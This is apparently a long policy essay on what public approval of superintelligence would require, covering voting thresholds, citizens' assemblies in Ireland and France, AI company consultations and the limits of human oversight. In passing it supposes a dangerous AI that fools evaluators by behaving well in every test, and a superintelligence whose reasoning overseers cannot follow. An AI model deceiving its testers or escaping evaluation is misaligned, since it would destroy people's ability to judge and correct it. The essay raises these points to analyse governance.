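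The required lead depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If people initially saw only a 1 percent chance that the system was safe, the lead would rise to 29. If each voter were right only 51 percent of the time, it would be 173, so even a unanimous vote of 100 people would not be enough. But raising the harm of a wrong approval from a thousand times to a million times would only double the lead, from about 17 to about 34.

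The required lead does not depend on the number of voters. Among a million people it is still just over 17, so a vote of 500,009 to 499,991 would be as convincing as one of 59 to 41. List concludes that a threshold meant for finding the truth should specify a lead, not a percentage. If a million people were each right 60 percent of the time, a two-thirds rule would reject a safe system practically every time, because only about 60 percent would vote for it.

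Nobody should stake humanity's future on 18 votes in a million, and the model's own assumptions show why. If a million independent voters were each right 60 percent of the time, they would split roughly 600,000 to 400,000. A near-tie would be almost impossible, so if one occurred, the assumptions would be false. In later work on Condorcet, Goodin uses the split in a large electorate to narrow the voters' competence to two possible values. If 60 percent vote one way, the average voter is right either about 60 percent of the time or about 40 percent, and we still have to decide which.

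A small lead is convincing when voters judge independently, because each voter adds evidence that the others lack. Suppose instead there is a 1 percent chance that a dangerous system would fool all the voters at once, perhaps by behaving well in every test. A unanimous yes would then put the odds of safety at 100 to 1 at best, a tenth of what is needed, and a billion more voters would not improve them. Shared errors like this are likely with superintelligence, since most voters would depend on the same few experts and on test results from the company that wanted approval.

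Voters may also be better at recognizing safety than danger, and List shows that group size then matters again. If voters correctly identify a safe system 60 percent of the time but a dangerous one only 55 percent of the time, a lead of 18 among 100 voters gives odds of about 50 to 1 in favor of safety. The same lead among 1,000 voters gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 against safety, because a safe system would have won by far more.

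Requiring unanimity could distort how people vote. Under unanimity, a juror who votes strategically knows that her vote to convict matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, so she may trust their evidence over her own doubts. List cites a model in which this leads juries to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, found that even voters with identical aims have reason to report their own judgment only if the threshold is already the best one. Strategic voting is a greater danger on a small safety board than in a national vote, where nobody expects their vote to decide the outcome.

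The right threshold depends mostly on why people disagree. The table shows the results of Condorcet's model, with voters who are right 60 percent of the time, and of the extended version of Rae's model, both applied to the same differences in cost.

| How much worse an unwanted or mistaken approval is | Votes needed out of 100 if people disagree only about the facts | Share needed if people want different things |
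|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 51 | More than 50% |
| 2 times | 51 | More than 66.7% |
| 9 times | 53 | More than 90% |
| 100 times | 56 | More than 99% |
| 1,000 times | 59 | More than 99.9% |

A vote on superintelligence would mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about values. Some people would vote no because they thought the system might kill them, and others because they did not want an AI to govern them even if it was perfectly safe. If voters judged the danger independently, a modest majority could in principle be evidence that the first group was wrong about it. That majority would not give the second group a reason to change their minds, because their objection is not a factual mistake that other people's votes could reveal.

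### Majorities in more than one group

A concurrent majority requires a majority in each of several groups, as well as or instead of an overall majority. Its chief theorist was John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who defended slavery. His history is a warning that a veto may go only to groups that are already organized and represented. The Southern states had seats in the Senate, while the people they enslaved had no vote.

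Double majority requirements are common. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (Qvortrup and Trueblood, 2023) describes how Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons for some proposals, and Australia requires a majority of both voters and states to amend its constitution. These rules block fewer proposals than their critics suppose. Swiss voters defeated 228 of 413 proposals between 1866 and 2015, but only nine failed because of the cantons. Przeworski calculates that having two legislative chambers has a similar effect, because even a small difference in how voters elect them means that a bill needs more than a bare majority of support to pass both.

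A worldwide majority alone could approve superintelligence over the opposition of most people in Africa or Europe. Also requiring majorities within countries or regions would prevent that. But if every member of the United Nations had to agree, a few thousand voters in Tuvalu could block it for eight billion people. The Council of the European Union avoids single-country vetoes on most laws by requiring the support of 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. A world body could use a similar rule, or require majorities in a few large regions, to keep continents from being overruled without giving small states a veto.

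Concurrent majorities protect people who are concentrated in one place. A religious minority that made up a fifth of every country would be outvoted in every one. Only a high threshold within each country would help people who are spread out in this way.

### Fixing the number beforehand

Canada offers an example of a threshold left vague. In 1995 Quebec voted on sovereignty, and the No side won with about 50.6 percent. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether a Yes would have entitled Quebec to leave. The court's 1998 opinion, *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, discussed what would follow from a vote by "a clear majority of Quebecers" on "a clear question". According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's entry of the same name, such a vote would not let the province leave on its own, but would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate.

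The judges left it to elected politicians to decide what a clear majority was. The Government of Canada's *Draft Bill to Give Effect to the Requirement for Clarity* gave an important role to the House of Commons because it is the only political institution that all Canadians elect. The bill also required a clear expression of the population's will before the government negotiated, because secession could end the citizenship of Canadians living in the province. The resulting Clarity Act of 2000 requires members of Parliament to consider the size of the majority and the turnout after the vote, but it sets no percentage. Quebec responded with its own law, under which 50 percent plus one vote is enough, so a 53 percent Yes vote would win under Quebec's law but might not meet the federal standard.

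The court was right that a majority can be large enough to start negotiations but not to finish them, and the same two steps would suit AI. A favorable vote on superintelligence could oblige governments to negotiate terms, including protection for the people who voted no, and a second vote could decide whether to accept them. But leaving the numbers vague is dangerous. Qvortrup and Trueblood think missing a threshold that everyone knew about does far less harm than quarreling afterwards about what the majority meant. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum required 55 percent of the votes and a turnout above half. Independence won with 55.5 percent, and the country became independent within weeks. A government that defined "strong public buy-in" only after seeing the result would face Canada's problem of deciding what majority is enough, with much more at stake.

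The rules for amending constitutions suggest a minimum. Amending Germany's requires two thirds of both chambers of parliament, and amending that of the United States requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal legal rights for women, fell three states short in 1982. Schwartzberg traces the shortfall to seven votes in three state senates, and the power this gave so few legislators is a good reason to dislike such rules. But these amendments are reversible, and Americans repealed Prohibition 14 years after adopting it. If a society requires two thirds or three quarters for a reversible change, it would be hard to justify requiring less for an irreversible one.

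### Making "strong public buy-in" measurable

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public buy-in but does not define it. A government would need to settle five things in advance to tell whether the public had agreed.

A ballot question has to name what people are approving, so it would need to describe the AI system, its powers and whether anyone could remove it. The Canadian court insisted on a clear question, and clarity matters even more here because few voters have any experience of what they would be choosing.

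The population also has to be specific, and it should include people who do not vote. Nearly 99 percent of the votes in Northern Ireland's 1973 referendum were for remaining in the United Kingdom, but almost the entire Nationalist community had boycotted it. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends against turnout requirements because they treat people who abstain as if they had voted no. That objection is reasonable for an ordinary law, but abstentions should not help the side that wants to make a permanent change, so the safest measure is the share of all adults who say yes.

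The required percentage depends on how much one thinks opponents would lose compared with what supporters would gain, as the extended version of Rae's model shows. A 70 percent threshold implies that each opponent would lose a little more than twice as much as each supporter would gain. If permanent rule by an AI would be ten times as bad for an unwilling person as missing it would be for a willing one, the threshold should be 91 percent. If a survey replaces a vote, support has to exceed the threshold by more than the sampling error.

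Support also has to last. Schwartzberg proposes that legislatures pass constitutional amendments twice, with time in between, instead of requiring a supermajority. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this merely favors the status quo by other means. He is right, but for an irreversible step the delay is useful because it gives people time to hear bad news and change their minds. A single advertising campaign would have a harder time winning two votes held several years apart, with a general election between them.

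Finally, people have to say how much risk they accept. A pollster could ask whether they would approve a given system if the chance of human extinction were one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or one in a million, and find the highest risk at which support still reached the threshold. Scientists would then have to show that the real risk was lower. This would leave the value judgment to the public and the estimate to scientists, who should work in separate teams with different methods so that they do not all make the same mistake.

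A complete condition might require two thirds of the world's adults, and a majority in every major region, to approve a described system twice, three years apart. The system's risk of causing human extinction would have to be no higher than one in a million, which still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Others may prefer different numbers, but a government could check whether the public had met these.

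## The institutions proposed and how they performed

A voting threshold is no use until some institution writes the question, informs the voters and acts on the result. For AI, reformers most often propose a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has become the leading advocate of citizens' assemblies on AI, sometimes writing with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) placed the idea in a worldwide tradition of public participation that includes New England town meetings and Indian village councils.

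Governments have run citizens' assemblies for two decades, and AI companies have held their own consultations since 2022. The ordinary people who took part have mostly done the work well. Whether the results had any effect depended on who had to act on them.

### What a lottery can represent

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes an assembly as a microcosm of the people it would help to govern. Everyone has a roughly equal chance of selection, and those selected get time, information and support that nobody could give to millions. In practice, organizers use quotas to match the group to the census on age, sex, class and region. Lobbyists cannot cultivate members in advance because nobody knows who they will be, and members can change their minds without worrying about reelection. But people may decline the invitation, and those willing to give up several weekends may differ from those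 who decline in ways the quotas don't cover.

A small group is also an imprecise sample. If 64 percent of 100 randomly chosen people support a proposal, support in the whole population could easily be anywhere from 55 to 73 percent, even before the members hear any evidence.

The difficulty is greater for a global assembly. If 100 people were drawn by lot from the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. A country of ten million would have one chance in nine of having a member. The Saami, who stopped the balloon flight over Kiruna, would have about one chance in a thousand. Organizers can reserve seats for small peoples with a lot at stake, but then somebody has to choose which peoples, and the lottery was meant to avoid such choices.

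### Ireland's two assemblies

In 1983 Irish voters amended their constitution to protect the right to life of the unborn, making nearly all abortion illegal. Politicians avoided the subject for decades. In 2016 parliament referred it to an assembly of 99 citizens, and Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) calls the result one of the most widely cited examples of deliberation shaping a public decision.

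Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the assembly, described its work to an Irish parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017). The members met over five weekends. Laffoy had planned four but added a fifth so that nobody would have to rush drafting the ballot papers. The members heard 25 experts. Laffoy chose them for their ability to give facts without arguing for a side, except in a session on ethics, where she wanted both sides argued. Six women described their crisis pregnancies, 17 campaign groups answered questions, and the public sent more than 13,000 submissions.

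The members held a series of ballots, each depending on the one before. First, 87 percent voted against keeping the article in full. Then 56 percent voted to replace or amend it, and 57 percent wanted the new text to give parliament explicit power to legislate on abortion. They next considered 13 possible grounds for a lawful abortion. Support ranged from 99 percent where the woman's life was at real physical risk to 64 percent for abortion without restriction as to reasons.

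In the referendum of May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters agreed to replace the article. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between the assembly's 64 percent and the public's 66 percent striking. The comparison slightly overstates how closely the assembly matched the public, because the two votes were on different questions. The referendum was about removing the constitutional ban, which 87 percent of the assembly had favored, a much larger share than among the public. However, the government had promised a law close to what the assembly wanted, so voters had a good idea of what law would follow a Yes vote.

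In March 2024, after another assembly, Ireland held two more referendums, and voters rejected both proposals. The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality had made 45 recommendations, including a duty on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care inside and outside the home. The government weakened this to a promise to "strive to support" care within families. It also proposed extending the constitution's protection to families based on "durable relationships" without explaining what those were. According to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 67.7 percent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 percent the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4 percent. VOA reported that all 39 constituencies voted against the care amendment, and that the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald saw little point in holding an assembly whose conclusions ministers would ignore.

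Voters' motives varied, and Glennon doubts that anyone can attribute the defeat to one cause. She thinks the abortion vote succeeded because a consensus for reform already existed, the assembly had a single topic, and it produced a detailed plan that politicians then adopted. If she is right, an assembly is better at turning agreement into a usable proposal than at creating agreement. That would limit what an assembly on superintelligence could do, because the people who want superintelligence and the people who fear it do not yet agree on a direction.

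The defeats of 2024 are still good evidence for the Irish system. Ireland's constitution can be changed only by referendum, so ministers could not treat the endorsement of a representative group of citizens as the country's agreement, and voters rejected the changes. Ireland also has an independent electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, which the law requires to report to parliament after a referendum. *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) was its first such report.

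Even the successful 2018 vote would fall far short of a strict test such as approval by two thirds of all adults. Turnout was 64 percent, and the 1.43 million people who voted Yes made up 42 percent of registered voters. That was more than enough for a law that a later parliament can amend.

### The French promise

After protests against a fuel tax, France chose 150 people by lot to find ways of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions. *Après 8 mois de travail, la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), from CESE, the state council that organized the convention, gives the target as a cut of at least 40 percent from the 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Emmanuel Macron went further than the Irish parliament by promising in advance to pass the convention's proposals on "unfiltered" to the government, to parliament or to a referendum.

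The members approved 149 measures in June 2020. Macron rejected three of them: a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometers an hour and a new preamble to the constitution. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, whose researchers watched the debates, records that he committed to the other 146. By December he was facing complaints that he was breaking his word, and was saying that something was not "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it.

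Forteza (2021), a member of parliament, took up the complaint that the government's climate bill had used the proposals only in part, in a question to the environment minister titled *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*. At their last meeting, in February 2021, the convention's members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10, Natura Sciences reported. That July the government dropped a promised referendum on putting climate protection into the constitution because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

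The record looks better over a longer period. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the state had implemented 20 percent of the recommendations and another 51 percent in modified form, though "modified" can include large changes. The members gave their mark too early to know this. The study also found that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation. That is a bad sign for AI, since an assembly that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to recommend regulation, which the French government tended to drop.

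*The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) describes the convention as a cautionary tale about a promise Macron had no power to keep, because only parliament can pass laws in France. The philosopher Charles Girard makes the same point in Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens' Climate Convention* (2021), and adds that the convention's task was too large. Five weekends were enough for the Irish to decide about one article, but eight were too few for 150 people to design a country's environmental, social and tax policy. The French members therefore leaned heavily on experts and produced a long list from which ministers could pick.

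More importantly, Girard doubts that an assembly's verdict shows what the whole people would think if everyone had the same time and information, as defenders of assemblies sometimes claim. He argues that two assemblies that hear the same evidence may reach different conclusions, so no single assembly's conclusion can be the people's considered view. He also argues that a nation cannot deliberate as 150 people do, so there is no fact about what it would decide if it did. Finally, months of study move the members' views away from those of the public they came from. The French members evidently thought so too, since they voted against sending most of their proposals to a referendum for fear that the electorate would reject them.

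An assembly's approval of superintelligence could not be the public's consent, however well the assembly worked, but it would be good evidence that a proposal can survive scrutiny by ordinary people. A near-unanimous vote would be weaker evidence than it looks if the organizers had pressed for agreement. *Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that in France a strong emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. The Irish ballots are a better model because they recorded how the members split on every question.

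### Assemblies on the genome and for the world

In 2020 the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global assembly on germline editing in *Science*. It would have at least 100 members from around the world, excluding professionals and campaigners. The pandemic made such a meeting impossible at the time. Australian researchers held a national jury the following year, but the global assembly apparently never met. The only institution designed to gather humanity's views on editing therefore produced no evidence on whether the 2015 condition was closer to being met.

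In 2022, Britain held a jury on embryo editing. Its 21 members all had personal experience of genetic conditions. After deliberating for four days, most of them concluded that the government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious conditions. The organizers had good reason to choose jurors who know what the diseases are like. But the verdict therefore shows what informed patients and relatives think, and a jury of the general public might have disagreed.

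The Global Assembly, a worldwide assembly on climate change, took place in 2021. Its organizers chose 100 locations by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups then recruited residents at each location and drew one member from among them by lot. The members met online for several weeks with interpreters and addressed a declaration to the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people who share no language can deliberate together, even when some of them have never used a computer for this purpose. The governments in Glasgow had not asked for the declaration and had no duty to answer it.

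Several groups want to do the same for AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists alternatives to a single assembly, such as a network of partners who organize local dialogues on a common plan and combine the results, or an expert body with money to put AI questions to existing assemblies. The second option would be cheap, and a standing climate assembly could immediately take up the environmental effects of data centers. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose secretariat is Connected by Data, launched its proposals around the time of the UN's AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026. It wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be a regular part of international AI governance. Its proposals so far would give citizens a place in the discussion but no power over its outcome.

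### What the AI companies asked

AI companies have consulted more people than any government has. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* gives figures for the main exercises.

| Company and year | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in its virtual reality products |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model to follow |
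| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public input on AI |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users, cultures and personal data |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for from it |

None of these bound the company that paid for it.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, came closest to changing a product. The company already trained its model, Claude, to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". It ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that runs what it calls alignment assemblies. CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* invited the public to suggest topics for these assemblies. Participants in the experiment proposed principles and voted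 on one another's. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a second constitution and trained a test model on it. The test model was less biased than the standard one in some areas, which is a reason to think public input can improve a model as well as make it more acceptable.

Anthropic later copied one principle, on respect for people with disabilities, into the list it used for its Claude 3 models. The company had chosen to consult the public and was free to set the public's work aside, and in January 2026 it replaced the whole list with a new constitution. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution with input from the model and a few outside experts, but none from the tens of millions of people who use the model.

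OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to build prototypes. Landemore, who advised the program, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta's forums were the most like real assemblies, because Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab put participants into small online groups to discuss the issue before they gave their opinions. Meta chose the subjects, which concerned its products' behavior. No company in the table asked people whether it should build a more powerful system.

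An assembly could instead have authority inside a company. In an article published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalls that she and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed replacing or supplementing the appointed members of OpenAI's board with an assembly drawn from all over the world. Such a board could refuse to go ahead, but it would govern only one company, and its refusal would give the lead to a rival with an ordinary board. OpenAI has not adopted the idea.

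### A global constitution in three stages

Landemore preferred a round of assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but by August 2026 she thought there might be too little time for this. She proposed starting with whatever was fast enough and adding the slower parts later.

AI models would first run a consultation. OpenAI, Google and Meta each reach about a billion people a month, more than any government or broadcaster has ever been able to question. Their chatbots would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and models would combine the answers into a short draft constitution within months. The draft could show where regions disagree. Landemore expects, for example, that people in the West would care more about individual privacy, and people in Africa and India more about development and control over data.

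In the next stage, participants would deliberate together online in real time, with AI systems moderating, and would correct the draft and the reasons the models had given for it. Cities and countries would then hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the draft. A draft would still be available if time ran out before the process was complete.

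She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not claim it would be law. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments and campaigners invoke it, and states that flout it damage their reputations. A country that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to chips. That seems optimistic, since the United States and China would be the most likely to refuse and have the most chips and research to withhold from others.

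Landemore raises most of the other objections herself. The users of a few chatbots are not a representative sample of humanity, and adding up the three companies' totals would count many people several times. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. The models are not neutral either. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which polls people in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society, and they tended to narrow the range of human moral views. A constitution that such models drafted from a billion answers could reflect the models' own biases. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of the disagreements, but the same few companies would own all the models.

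Those companies have a stake in the answers, which is a more serious problem than the models' opinions. In the British consultation on mitochondrial donation, people complained that the regulator both wanted the change and interpreted the public's view of it. With AI, the companies would write the questions, conduct the interviews and summarize the replies, using a system that may be good at persuading the people it interviews. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly to keep the companies from controlling the process. It would be safer for an independent body to control the questions and publish the raw answers from the start.

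The plan's questions do let people refuse, since someone asked what AI should never do can answer that nobody should build a superintelligence. If most of humanity gave that answer, the constitution would include it and the companies would know, but nothing in the plan would oblige them to stop.

### A witness between rivals

In September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a different role for assemblies in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They ask why AI companies and governments keep racing when so many of their leaders say they would prefer to slow down. They describe a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies resist binding rules by pointing to China, so ending the race between countries would remove the best excuse for the race between companies.

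Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's, than to the prisoner's dilemma many people take them for, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare, which is a poorer but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so they leave only when they stop trusting the others to stay.

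Some invented numbers show how much trust it takes. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two companies, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company that gives its rival a probability *p* of keeping its word expects 3*p* from slowing down, so it should slow down if

3*p* > 2, or *p* > 2/3.

If any of five rivals could independently spoil the slowdown, the chance that all five keep to it must exceed two thirds, so each must be about 92 percent reliable. Small doubts about each rival are therefore enough to keep everyone racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a company would get more than 3 by racing while its rival slowed down, so proof that the rival was slowing down would only make cheating more attractive.

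If the game is a stag hunt, the players need assurance that the others will cooperate, not a world government to end it. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But if a company hires its own evaluators and sets the risk limits they apply, their report will not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

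Whether this could work depends on what the governments in the race believe. If a government fears that superintelligence would ruin the winner too, it is in a stag hunt, and would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. A trustworthy witness would not change the mind of a government that expects to control superintelligence and gain a lasting advantage over its enemies, because that government is in a prisoner's dilemma and would do better by racing whatever the others did. President Trump's rejection of any international scheme to govern AI that September suggests that at least one of the two most important governments does not yet want such a witness.

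An assembly would also need technical inspectors to verify compliance, because its members could not find a hidden data center or tell from a training log whether a company was keeping to an agreed limit. Members who live in China or the United States would be subject to governments with an interest in what they said. The assembly could choose the limits that inspectors apply and hear their reports in public, which would make it harder for a company or a government to suppress an unfavorable one.

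An assembly of a hundred people chosen by lot has enough legitimacy to monitor whether an AI company keeps its promise to slow down. The company needs nobody's permission to slow down, so the assembly does not need authority over humanity to check that it does. The assembly would need that authority to declare the slowdown over and let companies go on to superintelligence.

### Referendums, parliaments and the United Nations

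A referendum is the only one of these institutions in which everyone can vote. It has the faults seen in Ireland, including low turnout and a yes-or-no question that cannot express conditions. A citizens' assembly can help by settling the conditions before the vote. In British Columbia, an assembly designed the electoral system that was put to a referendum in 2005, where it fell short of the 60 percent threshold. Nobody has held a worldwide referendum, and many governments would not allow an honest one.

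A national legislature, unlike an assembly or an opinion poll, can make unauthorized development a crime. Parliament's vote on mitochondrial donation had force because the treatment was illegal until then. But legislatures are open to lobbying and slow to act on what voters want. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 percent favored a pause in AI development and data center construction while safeguards were put in place. Meanwhile, Austin writes, a handful of executives and officials were making the decisions in private meetings. She wants any new arrangement to be representative, transparent and accountable. Congress is at least accountable to American voters, who can replace its members, but not to people in other countries.

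The United Nations has the opposite problem. It includes nearly every country but has little power over the two that matter most here, the United States and China. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, and resolutions on matters like AI do not bind anyone. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, think a great deal depends on who succeeds António Guterres as secretary-general, and they recall his insistence that AI "must always be under human control". A determined secretary-general could convene a global assembly and lend it standing, but would have no means of making a company or a great power obey.

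### Which tasks suit an assembly

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates four jobs that people often combine. It argues that assemblies are very well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, and to reviewing afterward whether institutions acted properly. It considers them badly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed and specialized knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share widely. The fourth job is responding to an emergency, when there is no time to convene an assembly, but one could decide in advance what officials may do so that they can act quickly within limits the public has accepted.

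The Irish and French cases support this division and suggest how to extend it to the decision about superintelligence.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Propose how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefits | Assembly | A question of values that people answer better after hearing evidence |
| Draft the question and conditions for a public vote | Assembly, with lawyers | The Irish members needed a whole extra weekend, and the result was usable |
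| Estimate how dangerous a given system is | Independent scientists | Members would only be choosing which expert to believe |
| Check that companies keep to a limit | Technical inspectors | Needs access to chips and training records |
| Stop a system in an emergency | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped set | Minutes may matter |
| Give or refuse permission | Voters and legislatures, in every country affected | An assembly's members have no authority over people who did not choose them |
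| Judge afterward whether officials stayed within the limits | Assembly, with auditors | Members have no careers to protect |

The Irish members worked on one question for five months, and voters decided it a year later. AI companies now release important new models every few weeks, so a particular model would be obsolete by the time an assembly reported on it. An assembly could still settle a question that does not change with each release, such as whether people want to be governed by machines at all.

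Reviewing officials' conduct is useful only if somebody can act on the review. An assembly that found a company had exceeded its limits could have the company prosecuted, provided courts still had power over it. After a handover to AI, an assembly that reached the same finding might have no institution able to act on it.

### Can later generations correct the exclusions?

Landemore admits that a constitution drafted from the answers of chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, because it would leave most people out. She replies that every constitutional tradition we now respect began with an exclusion at least as bad. Most early democratic constitutions were written by men for men, and later generations "built on them and corrected the exclusion over time" rather than declaring them void.

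This is a good reply for her own proposal, because the draft would bind nobody and the later stages exist to replace it. A flawed start does little harm when the text is easy to change, and people who missed the online consultation and dislike what it produced can say so in their national assembly.

AI developers might use the same argument for the transition itself, but they would be mistaken about how the earlier corrections happened. Their argument would be that no founding has ever had everyone's consent, that this one will not either, and that our descendants can correct whatever we get wrong.

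Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848 and gave the vote to men. In a 1959 referendum, two thirds of male voters rejected letting women vote in federal elections. In 1971, about two thirds approved it. Throughout those 123 years the constitution could be amended, and women still had some power. They could organize, publish and embarrass the government, some cantons let them vote locally, and the economy could not have run without their work. The men who held formal power were also their husbands and sons. In the United States, ending slavery took a civil war, in which nearly 200,000 Black soldiers and sailors fought for the Union.

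Correction therefore needed a procedure for changing the rules and people with enough power to force its use. A permanent handover would remove the procedure. It might also remove the power, because governments have usually extended rights to people whose labor, taxes or military service they needed. A superintelligence that could do all the work would need nothing from us. A benevolent superintelligence might still listen to complaints, but correction would then depend on its goodwill.

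The comparison is also wrong about what makes an old constitution legitimate. The US Constitution has a claim on Americans because they can vote under it and, with difficulty, amend it. Few of them think it binds them because 55 men drafted it in Philadelphia in 1787. Their power to change it now makes up for their ancestors' exclusion from writing it. Without that power, the exclusion would continue, and time would not make it more acceptable.

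Ireland's constitutional article on abortion had the same history on a smaller scale. Nobody under 52 at the May 2018 repeal referendum had been old enough to vote when the article was adopted in 1983. For 35 years it bound women who had no say in it, and some of them suffered badly under it. They could end it because the constitution included a procedure for amending it.

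## When public agreement would not count as consent

A signature on a hospital form does not prove that a patient consented. She may have misunderstood the operation, or signed because she thought the doctors would abandon her if she refused. A public vote for superintelligence could have similar faults even if it passed a high threshold in every country.

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, is the best-known statement of what makes consent valid. Under the Code and the later codes of medical ethics that refined it, a patient must receive the relevant facts and understand them. She must choose without undue pressure, have a real option to refuse, and be free to withdraw from an experiment once it has begun. Whether the public could withdraw from an AI transition depends on how the transition is designed, but the other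 conditions can fail before it starts.

People can consent to a risk that nobody fully understands. The first volunteers to take a new drug do this, and their consent is valid because the researchers admit what they don't know, start with a tiny dose and put only the volunteers at risk. An AI company could be equally candid that nobody knows what a superintelligence would do. But a trial of a weaker system would show only part of how a stronger one would behave, and people who had declined to take part would share the danger.

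Understanding is hard to check in a whole population. Medical researchers sometimes quiz volunteers before enrolling them, but a government should not turn away voters who fail a quiz. American states once used literacy tests that way to keep Black citizens from voting. A government could instead question a random sample of the people who voted yes. If 70 percent of adults approved a permanent handover to AI, but a third of those who approved thought they could cancel it later, only about 47 percent of adults would have agreed to a permanent handover.

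### Agreeing to a ruler nobody can follow

Even a fully informed public might be unable to judge an AI that governed it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for their laws. Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power, and his account requires citizens who can tell when a ruler interferes arbitrarily. Joseph Raz would let people obey an authority they don't understand, provided they can assess its track record.

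Rost tests the assumption on a case that favors the AI. He imagines a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do its job and has authority only over a defined field, such as checking treaty compliance. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. He judges the arrangement by six standards and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the continual growth of the AI's remit and society's dependence on a single system.

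He thinks the other two need new theory. If humans cannot follow the AI's reasoning, citizens cannot judge whether its justifications are acceptable, so it fails Rawls's test. It also fails Pettit's, because even a kind AI could interfere with people whenever it chose. The usual remedy for such power is to restrict or replace the officials who hold it, but the AI's power comes from the gap between its abilities and ours, which reforming the office would not close.

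Secrecy is a milder problem than incomprehensibility. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, even though its maker kept its workings secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that anyone with access could have understood. Rost calls this opacity and reserves "incomprehensibility" for reasoning that people could not follow even with full access. He concedes that if a superintelligence turned out to be merely opaque, better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the first of his two hard problems.

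People already defer to experts they cannot follow. Most voters accept that a central bank sets interest rates, though few could check its economic models. Rost replies that legislators with economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint another one. These checks are largely independent, so legislators can still replace the governor of a secretive bank. With a superintelligence, they would all fail together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the AI's work.

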